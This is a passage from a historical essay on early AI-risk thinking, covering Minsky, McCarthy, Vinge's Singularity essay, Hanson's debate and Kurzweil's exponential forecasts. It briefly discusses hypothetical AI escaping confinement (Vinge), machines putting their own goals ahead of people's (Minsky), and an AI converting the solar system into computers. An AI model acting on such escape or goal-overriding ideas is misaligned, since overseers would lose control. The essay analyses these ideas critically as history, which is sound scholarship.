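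Minsky denied having said it. According to evidence Muehlhauser collected from histories of AI, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, though no copy has turned up, and in a 1997 book he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project in the article, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or badly out of context, and that his group had never demonstrated the robot to Darrach. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

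Minsky said he had really agreed with McCarthy's joke that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could not find him endorsing it before 1981. In an interview for Web of Stories, he also recalled telling Kubrick that computers in 2001 would speak clearly without understanding much of what they said. He gave both accounts after the optimism had failed. On balance, the *Life* figure is too unreliable to count as Minsky's forecast. The 1967 forecast is reliably attributed to him, but it was also wrong.

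The dispute also affects the rest of the article. Anyone who rejects the forecast can't simply accept Darrach's other reporting on Minsky. Darrach wrote that Minsky feared the spiral of machines designing better machines "could get out of control", and that he said people might survive only as pets. According to the article, switching off a system that ran the economy or defended the country would be like cutting off the country's food, and the Russians were only three years behind. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert reportedly believed that somebody had to solve the problem of control before computers took charge of anything essential. Minsky said he had repeatedly warned the Pentagon.

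Better evidence comes from 1976, when McCarthy wrote comments on a draft paper of Minsky's about AI and its prospects. McCarthy complained that Minsky had promised to discuss the problems AI might bring and had then mostly reported what science fiction writers thought. Novelists need a conflict between roughly equal opponents, he pointed out, and this distorts their idea of what could go wrong. He offered some rules in place of HAL, the murderous computer in Kubrick's film:

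- Distinguish a program that gives advice from one that can act, and don't give a poorly understood program the power to act where a mistake could be disastrous.
- Distinguish taking ideas from a program's advice from following it on trust.
- Don't copy human motives, which evolved in other conditions and are full of oddities. Make the program obedient, and require it to give its user a full picture of the consequences of any action it is considering.

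McCarthy thought the last of these was attainable. He expected real dangers, though different ones from the novelists'. This was the beginning of a research problem, which included, for example, how a program decides which consequences belong in a full picture when there are too many to list. But McCarthy expected people to learn about suitable controls as they understood intelligence better, so he did not treat the problem as separate work.

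By the 1980s Minsky had described the problem much more precisely. In his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names* (1984), he expected people to stop writing programs in detail and instead express their intentions, which other programs would work out how to carry out. He saw three risks. The first was that programs free to choose their methods may misinterpret the goal, and their users may notice too late. The second was that people deceive themselves that their wishes are clear and only hard to put into words. The third, which he called the "ultimate risk", comes when people build goal-achieving programs that make themselves more and more powerful. He wrote that the slightest accident of careless design could then be enough for such machines to put their goals ahead of ours. LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, lists the epilogue in its history of the subject as an early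 statement of how hard it is to express what we want.

Minsky is often associated with a thought experiment in which someone asks a powerful AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Because more computing power improves its chances and its goal doesn't require it to leave anything for people, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone in the process. It does what the person asked, without malice or any goal of its own, but by means the person never considered. This is the first of the 1984 risks, with a much more powerful machine.

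The attribution is weak. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea, in slightly different words, "possibly originates" with Minsky, and refers readers to a discussion in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). The epilogue is more reliable evidence of what Minsky understood and when.

### Why he did not make it a research problem

The simplest explanation is that Minsky thought the danger was far away. This fits *Why People Think Computers Can't* (Minsky, 1982), where he wrote that giving machines the insight to change and improve themselves "might not be so wise", though it might also be the only way to make them much smarter. He wrote that "we're lucky" to leave future generations to choose whether to build machines better than ourselves, and he was sure they would want good reasons before building them.

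But the distance of the goal can't be the whole explanation, because in the 1960s Minsky expected success within a generation and still set the subject aside. And if he really believed success would take four to four hundred years, that range was no reason to wait, because it could have come in four.

His values probably mattered more by the 1990s. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, describes a 1993 interview in which Minsky said that machines would soon surpass people as scientists. Horgan, a science journalist, objected that this would be machine science, not human science, and Minsky called him a racist. Minsky said that people were "dressed up chimpanzees" and should devote themselves to creating beings smarter than they are. A former associate had warned Horgan to ignore any outrageous remark that Minsky did not make three times, but this one agrees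 with what Minsky published the next year. Someone who thinks of intelligent machines as a better version of us is unlikely to hurry to restrain them. But this doesn't explain 1984, when he plainly disliked the idea of machines putting their own goals first.

Minsky also reportedly found AI disaster stories hard to take seriously, because he expected people to test an AI at length before relying on it. Testing is a good safeguard when a program stays the same, but the programs in his own warning keep changing themselves after testing ends.

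Minsky also had limited power to set AI's agenda, at least by 1993. In the 1960s he had a new laboratory and generous military funding, and a few doctoral students could have started on the control problem. By 1993 he had prestige but few followers. He told Horgan that he did not consider the laboratory he had founded "a serious research institution at the moment", and that he couldn't get AI researchers to accept his main lesson about the mind, which was that people think well because they have many ways to represent a problem and switch when one fails. A typical program has only one way and breaks down when it fails. He had been urging the field to work on common sense since at least 1982, when he complained that too few researchers were trying to make programs reason by analogy. If he couldn't win support for that work, he would have had little chance of winning it for a problem that depended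 on the work succeeding.

Minsky may well have thought of control as a part of common sense. In a later book draft, *Part VI. Common Sense*, he complained that computers had no way to reflect on whether they had achieved a goal, or what it had taken. A machine that could do this would be more useful and probably safer. In a scene written for *The Turing Option* (1992), his novel with Harry Harrison, a programmer adds a manager to keep a machine's goals in order for all future situations. A colleague asks how anyone can fix such priorities in advance. The programmer replies that the machine will learn them, and carries on working. This answer is probably Minsky's, since he said in a 1991 interview, which Afflictor also reprints, that Harrison did most of the plotting while he invented the technology.

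On this view, researchers should first learn how minds work, and the means of control will follow. McCarthy had said nearly the same in 1976. This order makes sense as long as nobody can build a powerful machine before understanding it. But in his epilogue to *True Names*, Minsky had predicted that people would gladly leave the understanding to their programs.

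## Vernor Vinge: the Singularity essay of 1993

Vernor Vinge, who wrote *True Names*, came to the idea of machine supremacy through a problem in his fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out what technology could really do. By the early 1980s, Vinge thought that honest extrapolation led quite soon to minds that no human author could imagine.

He seems to have tried the idea on AI researchers before he published it. In an email discussion with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he recalled that an audience member at AAAI-82, a 1982 American AI conference, had told him that one version of the Singularity, in which people and their machines come to act as a single organism, had happened centuries ago. In January 1983, the magazine *Omni* published the column that Vinge calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In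 its opening, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

Vinge (2005) told a computing conference, in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, that he borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics to suggest a place where the rules change and prediction gets harder. He did not mean that anything would become infinite. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of a coming "singularity" in the 1950s, but Vinge thought he meant only ordinary progress getting faster, without the superhuman intelligence that Vinge considered essential to the Singularity.

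Vinge set out the full argument in March 1993 at VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored with the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Nine of the thirty entries in his list of sources are works of fiction, and in another he asks readers to help him find something Good had written. He cited only Moravec's *Mind Children* for the hardware trend on which his predicted date depended.

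### Four routes and a runaway

Vinge listed four ways in which technology could produce greater-than-human intelligence:

1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a superhuman mind.
3. People and computers become so closely connected that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

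Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. If each of the four had, say, a 30 per cent chance of success and they were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. But they aren't independent, because a stall in hardware would hurt all four. Vinge wrote that the first three depend largely on better hardware, and *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2013), a reprint with notes from 2003, adds that the fourth does too, indirectly.

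Vinge expected the event within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge specified that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called this range, which has not yet ended, reasonable in 2003 and repeated it in 2010.

Vinge expected that once something smarter than people was driving progress, it would create still smarter minds at ever shorter intervals. This is close to Good's argument, but Vinge added a reason for the speed. Natural selection tests an adaptation by whether the animals that have it survive. People can ask "what if" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster again would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. He thought the researchers who set this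 off might just be adjusting a few parameters and be as surprised as anyone. He thought the human era could then end within a month or two, or even a day or two.

Vinge also thought that nobody could prevent the Singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. This is a good argument against one country stopping alone. But Vinge also claimed that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was in deadly fear of it. He gave no historical evidence for that claim, and his only example of a ban came from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*.

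Vinge also did not expect people to stay safe by confining such a mind or building rules into it. He thought a mind far faster than its keepers would eventually escape, and that rules strict enough to work would leave a machine less capable than its unrestricted competitors. Researchers could have studied how much a given restriction reduces a machine's ability, but Vinge treated the answer as obvious.

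### Signs that he was wrong

Unusually for a forecaster, Vinge described what people should expect to see if his forecast was failing. He started from the 1992 Thinking Machines workshop "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks". The participants generally agreed that a mind can exist outside living tissue, though Vinge admitted that the title had probably not attracted many people who thought otherwise. They disagreed widely about hardware, but a majority accepted Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away.

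That estimate gives a range of 2002 to 2032, which is consistent with Vinge's window. However, the workshop's majority was not an independent check on that window, because Vinge had also taken his hardware trend from Moravec. Vinge's account of the workshop rested on a personal communication from Kurt Thearling and gave no count of how many participants held each view.

The range also fits his window less well than it seems to. Vinge expected many false starts with the software, so self-aware machines would arrive only when hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. If "substantially" means ten times, and hardware power doubles every two years, this adds nearly seven years. The workshop's range then becomes roughly 2009 to 2039, and Vinge was counting on the earlier part of it, at least for machine minds.

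Vinge thought the Singularity might never come if single neurons turned out to compute far more than most people believed. Better hardware requires more complicated designs, and eventually people can't manage the complexity without automating the design work. If computers were still far too weak to take over that work, hardware would stop improving long before it matched the brain. Vinge expected that performance curves would then start levelling off in the early 2000s. People would have excellent electronics, but no machine would ever wake up, and technical progress would end in a golden age like the one the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

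This was a useful sign because Vinge said both what to look for and when. In his own judgment, it did not appear. In a talk at an applied AI conference, Vinge (2010) said that hardware still seemed to be advancing as Moravec had projected.

By then he thought the greater danger to his forecast lay in software. In his 2003 notes he wrote that the essay had missed the strongest argument against the Singularity, which is that people may get the hardware and still be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind. He summed this up in a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". If *H* is the effectiveness of the hardware and *E* is the most that any software running on it can achieve, then

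*E* = *k* log *H*, where *k* is a constant.

Under this law, each doubling of hardware power adds the same fixed amount to what software can do, so a second millionfold increase in power would improve software no more than the first did. If hardware power doubled every two years, software would improve at a constant rate, and there would be no runaway. Vinge did not say how to measure the effectiveness of software, so nobody could test the law as it stood.

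Vinge suggested watching whether large software projects kept failing and whether programmers could borrow methods from biology for very large networks and parallel computers. In his 2005 talk he mentioned neural networks and genetic programming, and imagined programming as a kind of training or teaching. The use of biological methods was the better sign to watch, since the most capable AI systems of the 2020s came from training large neural networks.

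### The intelligence-amplification projects

Vinge thought people could not stop the Singularity but could influence how it started. He compared this to triggering an avalanche, where a small push matters but it may be unclear which push is right. The approach he considered at greatest length was intelligence amplification, or IA, which means raising human ability through tools, networks and interfaces instead of building a separate machine mind.

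Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind. He estimated that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He wanted computer scientists to recognise that work on networks and interfaces could have results as profound as those of AI, and to choose some projects with this in mind, but he did not want less money for AI research.

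People usually remember the essay for its forecast, but it also lists research projects. Vinge said that computer science departments of the time could do the following seven.

| Project | What Vinge proposed | Where he thought it stood in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint problem-solving | Displays and controls that let people use their intuition to steer a program's search for the best solution | People normally left such problems to the machine |
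| Art | Merging a computer's power to generate images with a person's taste | Much work on labour-saving tools; the artist Karl Sims had gone further |
| Chess | Admitting teams of a person and a computer to some tournaments | Programs could already beat almost everybody |
| Mobile access | Interfaces that free people from sitting in front of a computer | Already well under way, for economic reasons |
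| Decision support | Programs that take guidance from the user as well as giving information | A popular product, but perhaps too much like consulting an oracle |
| Group work | Local networks that make a team more effective than its members | Already a popular commercial product |
| The Internet | Using it as a combined human and machine tool | Progressing fastest of all |

He added some projects that needed biologists. Engineers could already connect nerves to silicon, which would help people with artificial limbs. A direct link into the brain of only 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise only pick from menus. Tapping the optic nerve might give a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. He also suggested giving animal embryos access to simulated neural structures while their brains were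 forming.

A faster connection would not necessarily make anyone much more intelligent. By Landauer's estimate, which Minsky borrowed, people retain about 2 bits a second, so a link carrying a million bits a second would deliver data half a million times faster than its user could learn it. Vinge's chess teams avoid this problem because the computer does part of the analysis and passes on only the results.

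The chess proposal was also the most promising way to start a field. Vinge argued that admitting computers to tournaments had helped AI research, and that admitting teams of humans and computers could do the same for intelligence amplification (IA). DARPA's common tests had similarly helped speech recognition.

By 2003 Garry Kasparov had developed matches between computer-assisted players, called "advanced chess". Vinge reported this in his notes but claimed no credit for it. Kasparov's loss to Deep Blue had given him his own reasons to wonder what a player could do with the help of such a program. Vinge had proposed admitting human-computer teams to general tournaments, and as far as he knew, these tournaments still did not allow them.

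Mobile computing, group software and the Internet went on to change ordinary life. But companies and universities were working on them before Vinge wrote the essay, as he pointed out, and the same was true of nerve connections and Sims's art, so there is little reason to think that the essay caused any of these projects. In his 2010 talk, Vinge said that hundreds of thousands of serious researchers were working on the various paths to the Singularity, many without knowing that they were part of the enterprise.

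Vinge's list would not have produced much research on safety even if every department had adopted it. He picked projects that would advance people towards the Singularity by the IA path. He had hoped this path would prove clearly safer, but after looking back over the list he admitted that it had not. About all he was sure of was that the projects deserved consideration and might give people more options.

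One of Vinge's informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have led people to see competition as deadly, so a creature built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human. In 2010 he still thought that sudden, extreme amplification would not be especially safe, because people are "naturally bloody-minded".

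*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a shorter version of the essay, kept the admission but toned down his comments on the Internet. It left out his warning that the Internet might bring about the Singularity before anything else on the list, and his remark that even an Internet that woke up together with all mankind could seem a nightmare.

Vinge's doubts about safety could have started a research agenda on which kinds of amplification are least dangerous, who should have them first, and whether introducing them gradually would help. He raised the worry in one paragraph, then turned to the philosophy of superhuman minds and asked what becomes of the self when a mind can copy and merge parts of itself.

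### Hanson's discussion

In 1998, the year he published his criticism of Moravec, Robin Hanson also tried to get the idea of the Singularity examined properly. Hanson (1998) explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that thousands of conversations on the subject had ranged so widely that they rarely tested any one claim. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and thirteen did. Vinge answered them, and the argument continued for two weeks on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technology. Good, Minsky, Moravec and Stent were invited but were not among the thirteen.

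Hanson mainly disputed the speed of the runaway. He read Vinge as claiming that progress gets faster as the processors behind it get faster. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become enormously faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress.

Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that computers might not have enough power yet to make a difference. He suggested that problem-solving might grow with their total power if that power rose to thousands and then millions of times that of all human brains. Hanson answered that even this would give a doubling time of perhaps two years. An economy that doubled every two years would grow by about 41 per cent a year, which would be astonishing but would not transform the world in a month.

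To get something faster, the machines have to speed up their own improvement. Hanson took up a simple model of this by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI who was one of the thirteen. Suppose researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and then computers take over the research. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next one takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is

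2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which computing power is infinite, at least on paper.

In the model, every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. If each doubling instead takes *g* times as much thinking as the one before, it lasts *g*/2 times as long. When *g* is less than 2, the doublings get shorter and the total time is still finite. When *g* is exactly 2, every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential, as it was under Moore's law. When *g* is more than 2, progress slows down. The dispute is therefore about whether the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the researchers' speed.

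Hanson thought the historical record was against the explosive case. The human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time of computer hardware, and he doubted that twice as many computer researchers would halve that time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the model to illustrate feedback, and that it left out improvements in the quality of thought. That is a fair defence of the model, but it is not evidence for the explosive case. Some of the thirteen also pointed out that a very fast mind would still have to wait for experiments and work with slower people and institutions.

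Finney challenged the claim that people could know nothing about a world of superhuman minds. Vinge had suggested that people would understand such minds about as well as a goldfish understands people. Finney pointed out that butterflies avoid large animals, which works quite well against humans, and that lice and cockroaches thrive among people without understanding them. People might likewise predict the few things about superhuman minds that matter most to humans. This point is modest but important for anyone considering research, because there would be nothing to study if nothing could be known.

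When Vinge joined the email discussion, he reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of another few years of technical progress and that progress after that would be harder to understand than past progress. Hanson gave up, writing that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his dramatic opinions about timing and speed. This was a little harsh, since Vinge had published his dates and given a reason for the speed. But he had never offered a model that others could check, and the discussion, which was the best attempt to examine his idea, did not produce one.

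In September 1998, Vinge ranked the possibilities in the order he would bet on them. His first bet was a very fast takeoff from huge numbers of small networked devices. His second was that there would be no Singularity, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of software. Intelligence amplification tied for third.

### Planning for a future without the Singularity

In February 2007, Vinge devoted a talk at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, to the possibility that the Singularity would not happen. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still called the Singularity the most likely outcome barring a catastrophe, but he thought a good science fiction writer or planner should always consider the alternatives.

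In the future he described, hardware stops improving because nobody can write software that makes use of it. Software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. A bug in a fully automatic air traffic control system, for example, could bring a dozen aircraft to the same point at once, whereas human controllers occasionally let two collide. After enough failures of this kind, customers stop wanting faster chips and manufacturers stop developing them, so Moore's law ends even though physics would have allowed it to continue. Vinge called this the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes asking where the Singularity is.

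This reverses the order of events in the 1993 essay, where hardware limits kept machines from "waking up". It also makes the forecast harder to refute, because hardware could improve for decades before the failure of software stopped that improvement.

Vinge then sketched three longer-term futures. In one, the great powers return to threatening each other with nuclear arsenals and eventually use them. In another, population falls gently and everyone becomes rich. In the third, civilisation goes through repeated disasters and recoveries. He thought the third much more plausible than the second, and worried that people knew almost nothing about how such recoveries work.

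Vinge mainly recommended building self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, so that one disaster could not kill everyone. Putting a kilogram into low orbit cost $5,000 to $10,000, and he wanted that cut at least tenfold before governments started any other major programme of human spaceflight. He suggested prizes, guaranteed orders for any company that met a target price, and a return to basic research at NASA. He also recommended research into longer lives, reasoning that people who expected to be alive in 500 years would take more care of the future.

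These were definite proposals, with a numerical target and a way to pay for the work. The 1993 essay had offered little for steering the Singularity itself besides the amplification projects whose safety Vinge doubted. In his 2003 notes he did say that a takeoff over decades would leave room for planning and careful experiment, while one over a few hundred hours would be very hard to plan for. But in 2007 he said in a talk that the Singularity, almost by definition, made long-term thinking "an impractical thing".

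## Ray Kurzweil: dated predictions from exponential trends

Ray Kurzweil thought people could plan for the Singularity because he believed the trends behind it were regular enough to predict its date. He was an inventor in pattern recognition, the branch of computing that gets machines to recognise things such as printed letters and spoken words. According to the byline of *Kurzweil's Law* (2004), he was the principal developer of the first "omni-font" character recognition, which could read print in any ordinary typeface.

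Kurzweil took up forecasting for business reasons. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) recalled realising some thirty years earlier that most inventors fail because of bad timing, even when their gadgets work. He began collecting data on how fast technologies were improving so that he could design each product for the world that would exist when he finished it.

Four books followed. MIT Press published *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), a history of AI with 23 articles by other writers, including Minsky. Sweeney (2003) notes in *That's AI?* that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig drew on it for a definition of AI in their standard 1995 textbook. Kurzweil's book ended with machines more intelligent than people, but he later admitted that he had found it difficult to see beyond that. The trade publisher Viking published the other three. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999)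 contained predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029 and that the Singularity would come in 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

### The law of accelerating returns

All his dates depend on what he called the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued for it roughly as follows:

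1. People use the best methods from one stage of technology to create the next stage. Each stage therefore goes faster, and the rate of progress grows exponentially.
2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it. The rate of exponential growth therefore rises too.
3. Any single technique improves slowly, then quickly, and then reaches its limits, in an S-shaped curve. Engineers then switch to a new technique, and the overall growth continues.

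Kurzweil's best evidence came from computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers, starting with the electromechanical machines used in the 1890 American census. Moore's law described only the fifth technology, integrated circuits, which followed electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he put the total gain over the past century at a factor of a trillion. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

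This is much better evidence than the five data points Moore started with. It shows that computing kept improving after four techniques had reached their limits, but four switches are a small sample to generalise from, and they don't guarantee that a sixth technique will be ready when the fifth runs out.

Kurzweil also offered a mathematical model, which he set out most clearly in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Let *V* be the computing power a dollar buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to the power they have:

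*V* = *c*₁*W* and d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*, so d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*.

Something that grows at a rate proportional to its size grows exponentially. Kurzweil then let the resources that people devote to computing, *N*, also grow exponentially, so that d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*. This makes knowledge follow a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

The crucial assumption is that *c*₂ stays constant, meaning a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. If discoveries instead become harder in proportion to what people already know, *c*₂ falls as fast as *W* rises, the two cancel out, and knowledge grows only linearly at a fixed level of spending. Kurzweil called his assumptions conservative because separate innovations multiply one another's effects. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about the same thing in 1998.

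Kurzweil also considered stronger feedback, such as d*W*/d*t* proportional to *W*², which makes knowledge infinite at a definite date. He rejected this because matter and energy are finite. He therefore used "Singularity" to mean a period of extremely fast change in which no quantity becomes infinite.

Kurzweil also narrowed the law over time. In 2001 he applied it to all of technology, "indeed to any true evolutionary process". By 2010, when people asked why razors had not gone from four blades to eight, he replied that the law covers only information technologies. This version is easier to defend, but it can't support claims about progress in general, including his most famous figure.

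### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil often said that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He got there by assuming that the rate doubles every decade. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the first contributes 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second 10 × 4 = 40, and so on for ten decades:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460.

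His other figures fit the same method. In 2001 he expected a century of progress in the next 25 years, and the method gives 20 + 40 + (5 × 8) = 100 years. In *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a talk at the Long Now Foundation, he equated the changes of the next 90 years with those of the last 10,000, and the method gives 10,220 years for nine decades. Counting each decade at the rate it starts with would give 10,230 years for the full century, and letting the rate rise smoothly would give about 14,800. His method therefore gives higher totals than these alternatives, but by no more than a factor of two.

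Half of the 20,460 years fall in the 2090s, so the figure depends on the doubling continuing without a break until then.

It also needs a unit of progress, which Kurzweil never defined. *How Much Progress?*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), notes that when something doubles every decade, each decade adds about as much as all earlier decades together. Progress from 1992 to 2002 would then equal all earlier human progress since a million years BC, a claim the post rejects under any reasonable definition of progress.

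Kurzweil applied much the same doubling to the twentieth century. In his article *Reinventing humanity*, he wrote that all the century's achievements amounted to about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000. This weakens the possible reply that doubling used to take longer, which would make the distant past count for more. If the rate doubled every decade from 1900, then 1903, the year of the Wright brothers' first flight, contained as much progress as about half a day in 2000. Steady doubling may be a reasonable assumption for calculations per dollar, but it is a strange way to measure everything people have achieved.

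The ten-year doubling came from a small set of data. In a note to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil measured the rate of progress by how long it took a quarter of the American population to adopt an invention. The telephone took 35 years, the radio 31 and the World Wide Web 7. Adoption time fell by an average of 1.6 per cent a year between radio and the Web, but by 7.4 per cent a year between the mobile phone and the Web. Kurzweil used the 7.4 per cent figure, which halves the adoption time in about nine years.

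With the long-run average of 1.6 per cent, the rate of progress would double only about every 43 years, and the twenty-first century would contain about 250 years of progress instead of 20,000. Kurzweil had a reason to prefer the steeper figure, since each interval had shown a faster fall than the one before. Still, most of the difference between 250 and 20,000 depends on one pair of inventions, and the later of the two, the Web, was unusually easy to adopt because many households already had the computer and telephone line they needed. Adoption times also measure how quickly people buy things rather than how quickly researchers discover them.

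For the much longer trend, Kurzweil used milestones in the history of life and technology, and critics suspected him of picking events that fitted his curve. He replied, fairly, that Theodore Modis, a professor at a business school in Mexico, had gathered thirteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and had grouped their 203 events into 28 milestones. Using other people's lists protects against one author's bias, but not against a bias that all the authors share. People today know recent history in more detail, so they are likely to list the computer and the Internet separately while treating a hundred million years of evolution as one event. Their milestones would crowd together near the present even if change had not sped up. Modis added that some dates were imprecise and that the milestones might not be equally important.

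A contributor to a 2005 Econlib discussion applied Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade to productivity, which economists measure. If productivity had grown by 3.5 per cent a year in the decade to 2005, it should grow by 7 per cent a year in the decade to 2015 and 14 per cent in the decade to 2025. American productivity growth fell far short of both figures. Either economic output is a poor measure of the progress Kurzweil had in mind, or the rate of that progress was not doubling every decade.

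### Brain scans, 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was simpler than Moravec's. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. This is 200 times Moravec's figure, or fewer than eight doublings. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023.

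Kurzweil agreed that hardware as powerful as the brain would not be enough, and wrote that "the software of intelligence" was also critical. He thought the best way to get it was to copy the brain's design. Researchers could freeze a brain, slice it very thinly and record every connection. Scanners outside the skull would also become sharp enough to show single connections in a living person. He thought the most practical method would be to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries. Engineers would then model the brain region by region and combine the models.

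In 2001 Kurzweil expected these tiny robots to be workable by 2030, which would have been too late to help with a machine due in 2029. By 2005 he expected people to routinely have them in their bloodstreams in the 2020s.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument by a project that studies AI forecasts, explains that Kurzweil expected the software to be ready because the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, databases of brain scans were growing about as fast, and working models followed soon after the data. But AI Impacts notes that he never compared the pace of software progress with that of hardware, or measured it in years, so it is unclear whether the software would arrive in time. Researchers' understanding of the brain may also grow more slowly than the number of scans.

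Kurzweil described another route in 2001, though he found it less compelling. Engineers could train large neural networks to understand language and then have them read the world's books, magazines and journals. This is much closer to how companies built the language models of the 2020s than anything he wrote about scanning brains.

He reached 2045 by adding up hardware:

1. By the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing.
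2. Each year's new computers will therefore perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, about as many as all living human brains together.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. Each year's new computers will then have a billion times the capacity of all those brains.

He did not count the early 2030s as the Singularity, because he thought human intelligence would not yet have expanded enough. He never explained why a billion was the right multiple, and AI Impacts asks why the much earlier point at which machines match all human brains would not already be a profound disruption. (Kurzweil's appendix also puts the price in the last step at around 2049, a few years later than the chapter does.)

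The last step, from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶, takes thirty doublings, and he allowed about thirteen years for them, or one every five months. If computing kept doubling once a year, as it was when he wrote, it would reach 10²⁶ in the early 2060s. So his date depends on the double exponential. His evidence for that was the fall in the doubling time from three years to one during the twentieth century.

Kurzweil was calm about what would happen to people. He expected them to merge with their machines, so that civilisation would remain human even when most of its intelligence was no longer biological. He did write that technical progress would "literally get out of our control" and that people would lose the illusion that they could pull the plug. But he thought the superhuman minds would seem like "transcendent servants" to anyone who stayed unenhanced, because they would need only a trivial part of their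 intelligence to look after such people. That ease would not give them a reason to be kind, and Kurzweil did not propose a way to make sure they would be.

### The complexity brake

Critics mostly attacked Kurzweil's inference from hardware to intelligence. The philosopher John Searle, reviewing *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books, described the book as an extended reflection on Moore's law and asked why more computing power should produce intelligence. Searle held that computers only manipulate symbols and understand nothing. In 2005 Kurzweil answered that this was true of rule-based programs, but that his field was moving towards self-organising systems modelled on biology. He said that no measurement could settle whether such systems would be conscious, and predicted that most people would come to believe they were.

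Others complained that software does not improve the way hardware does. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, Kurzweil replied with an example from speech recognition, his own trade. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program that knew 1,000 words, could not follow continuous speech and needed three hours of training. By the time he was writing, he said, a far better one cost $50. The example shows that software can improve greatly on a task with a clear measure of success. DARPA's evaluations had given speech recognition such a measure, but there was no agreed measure for general intelligence.

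Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made a more specific objection in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument, researchers could get that software in one of three ways:

- by understanding the brain in scientific detail
- by duplicating brains
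- by building something equivalent from scratch

Allen and Greaves thought that understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration in science, but they expected a "complexity brake" instead. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so its structure becomes harder to understand as they learn more. In Kurzweil's model, this means that *c*₂ falls as *W* rises.

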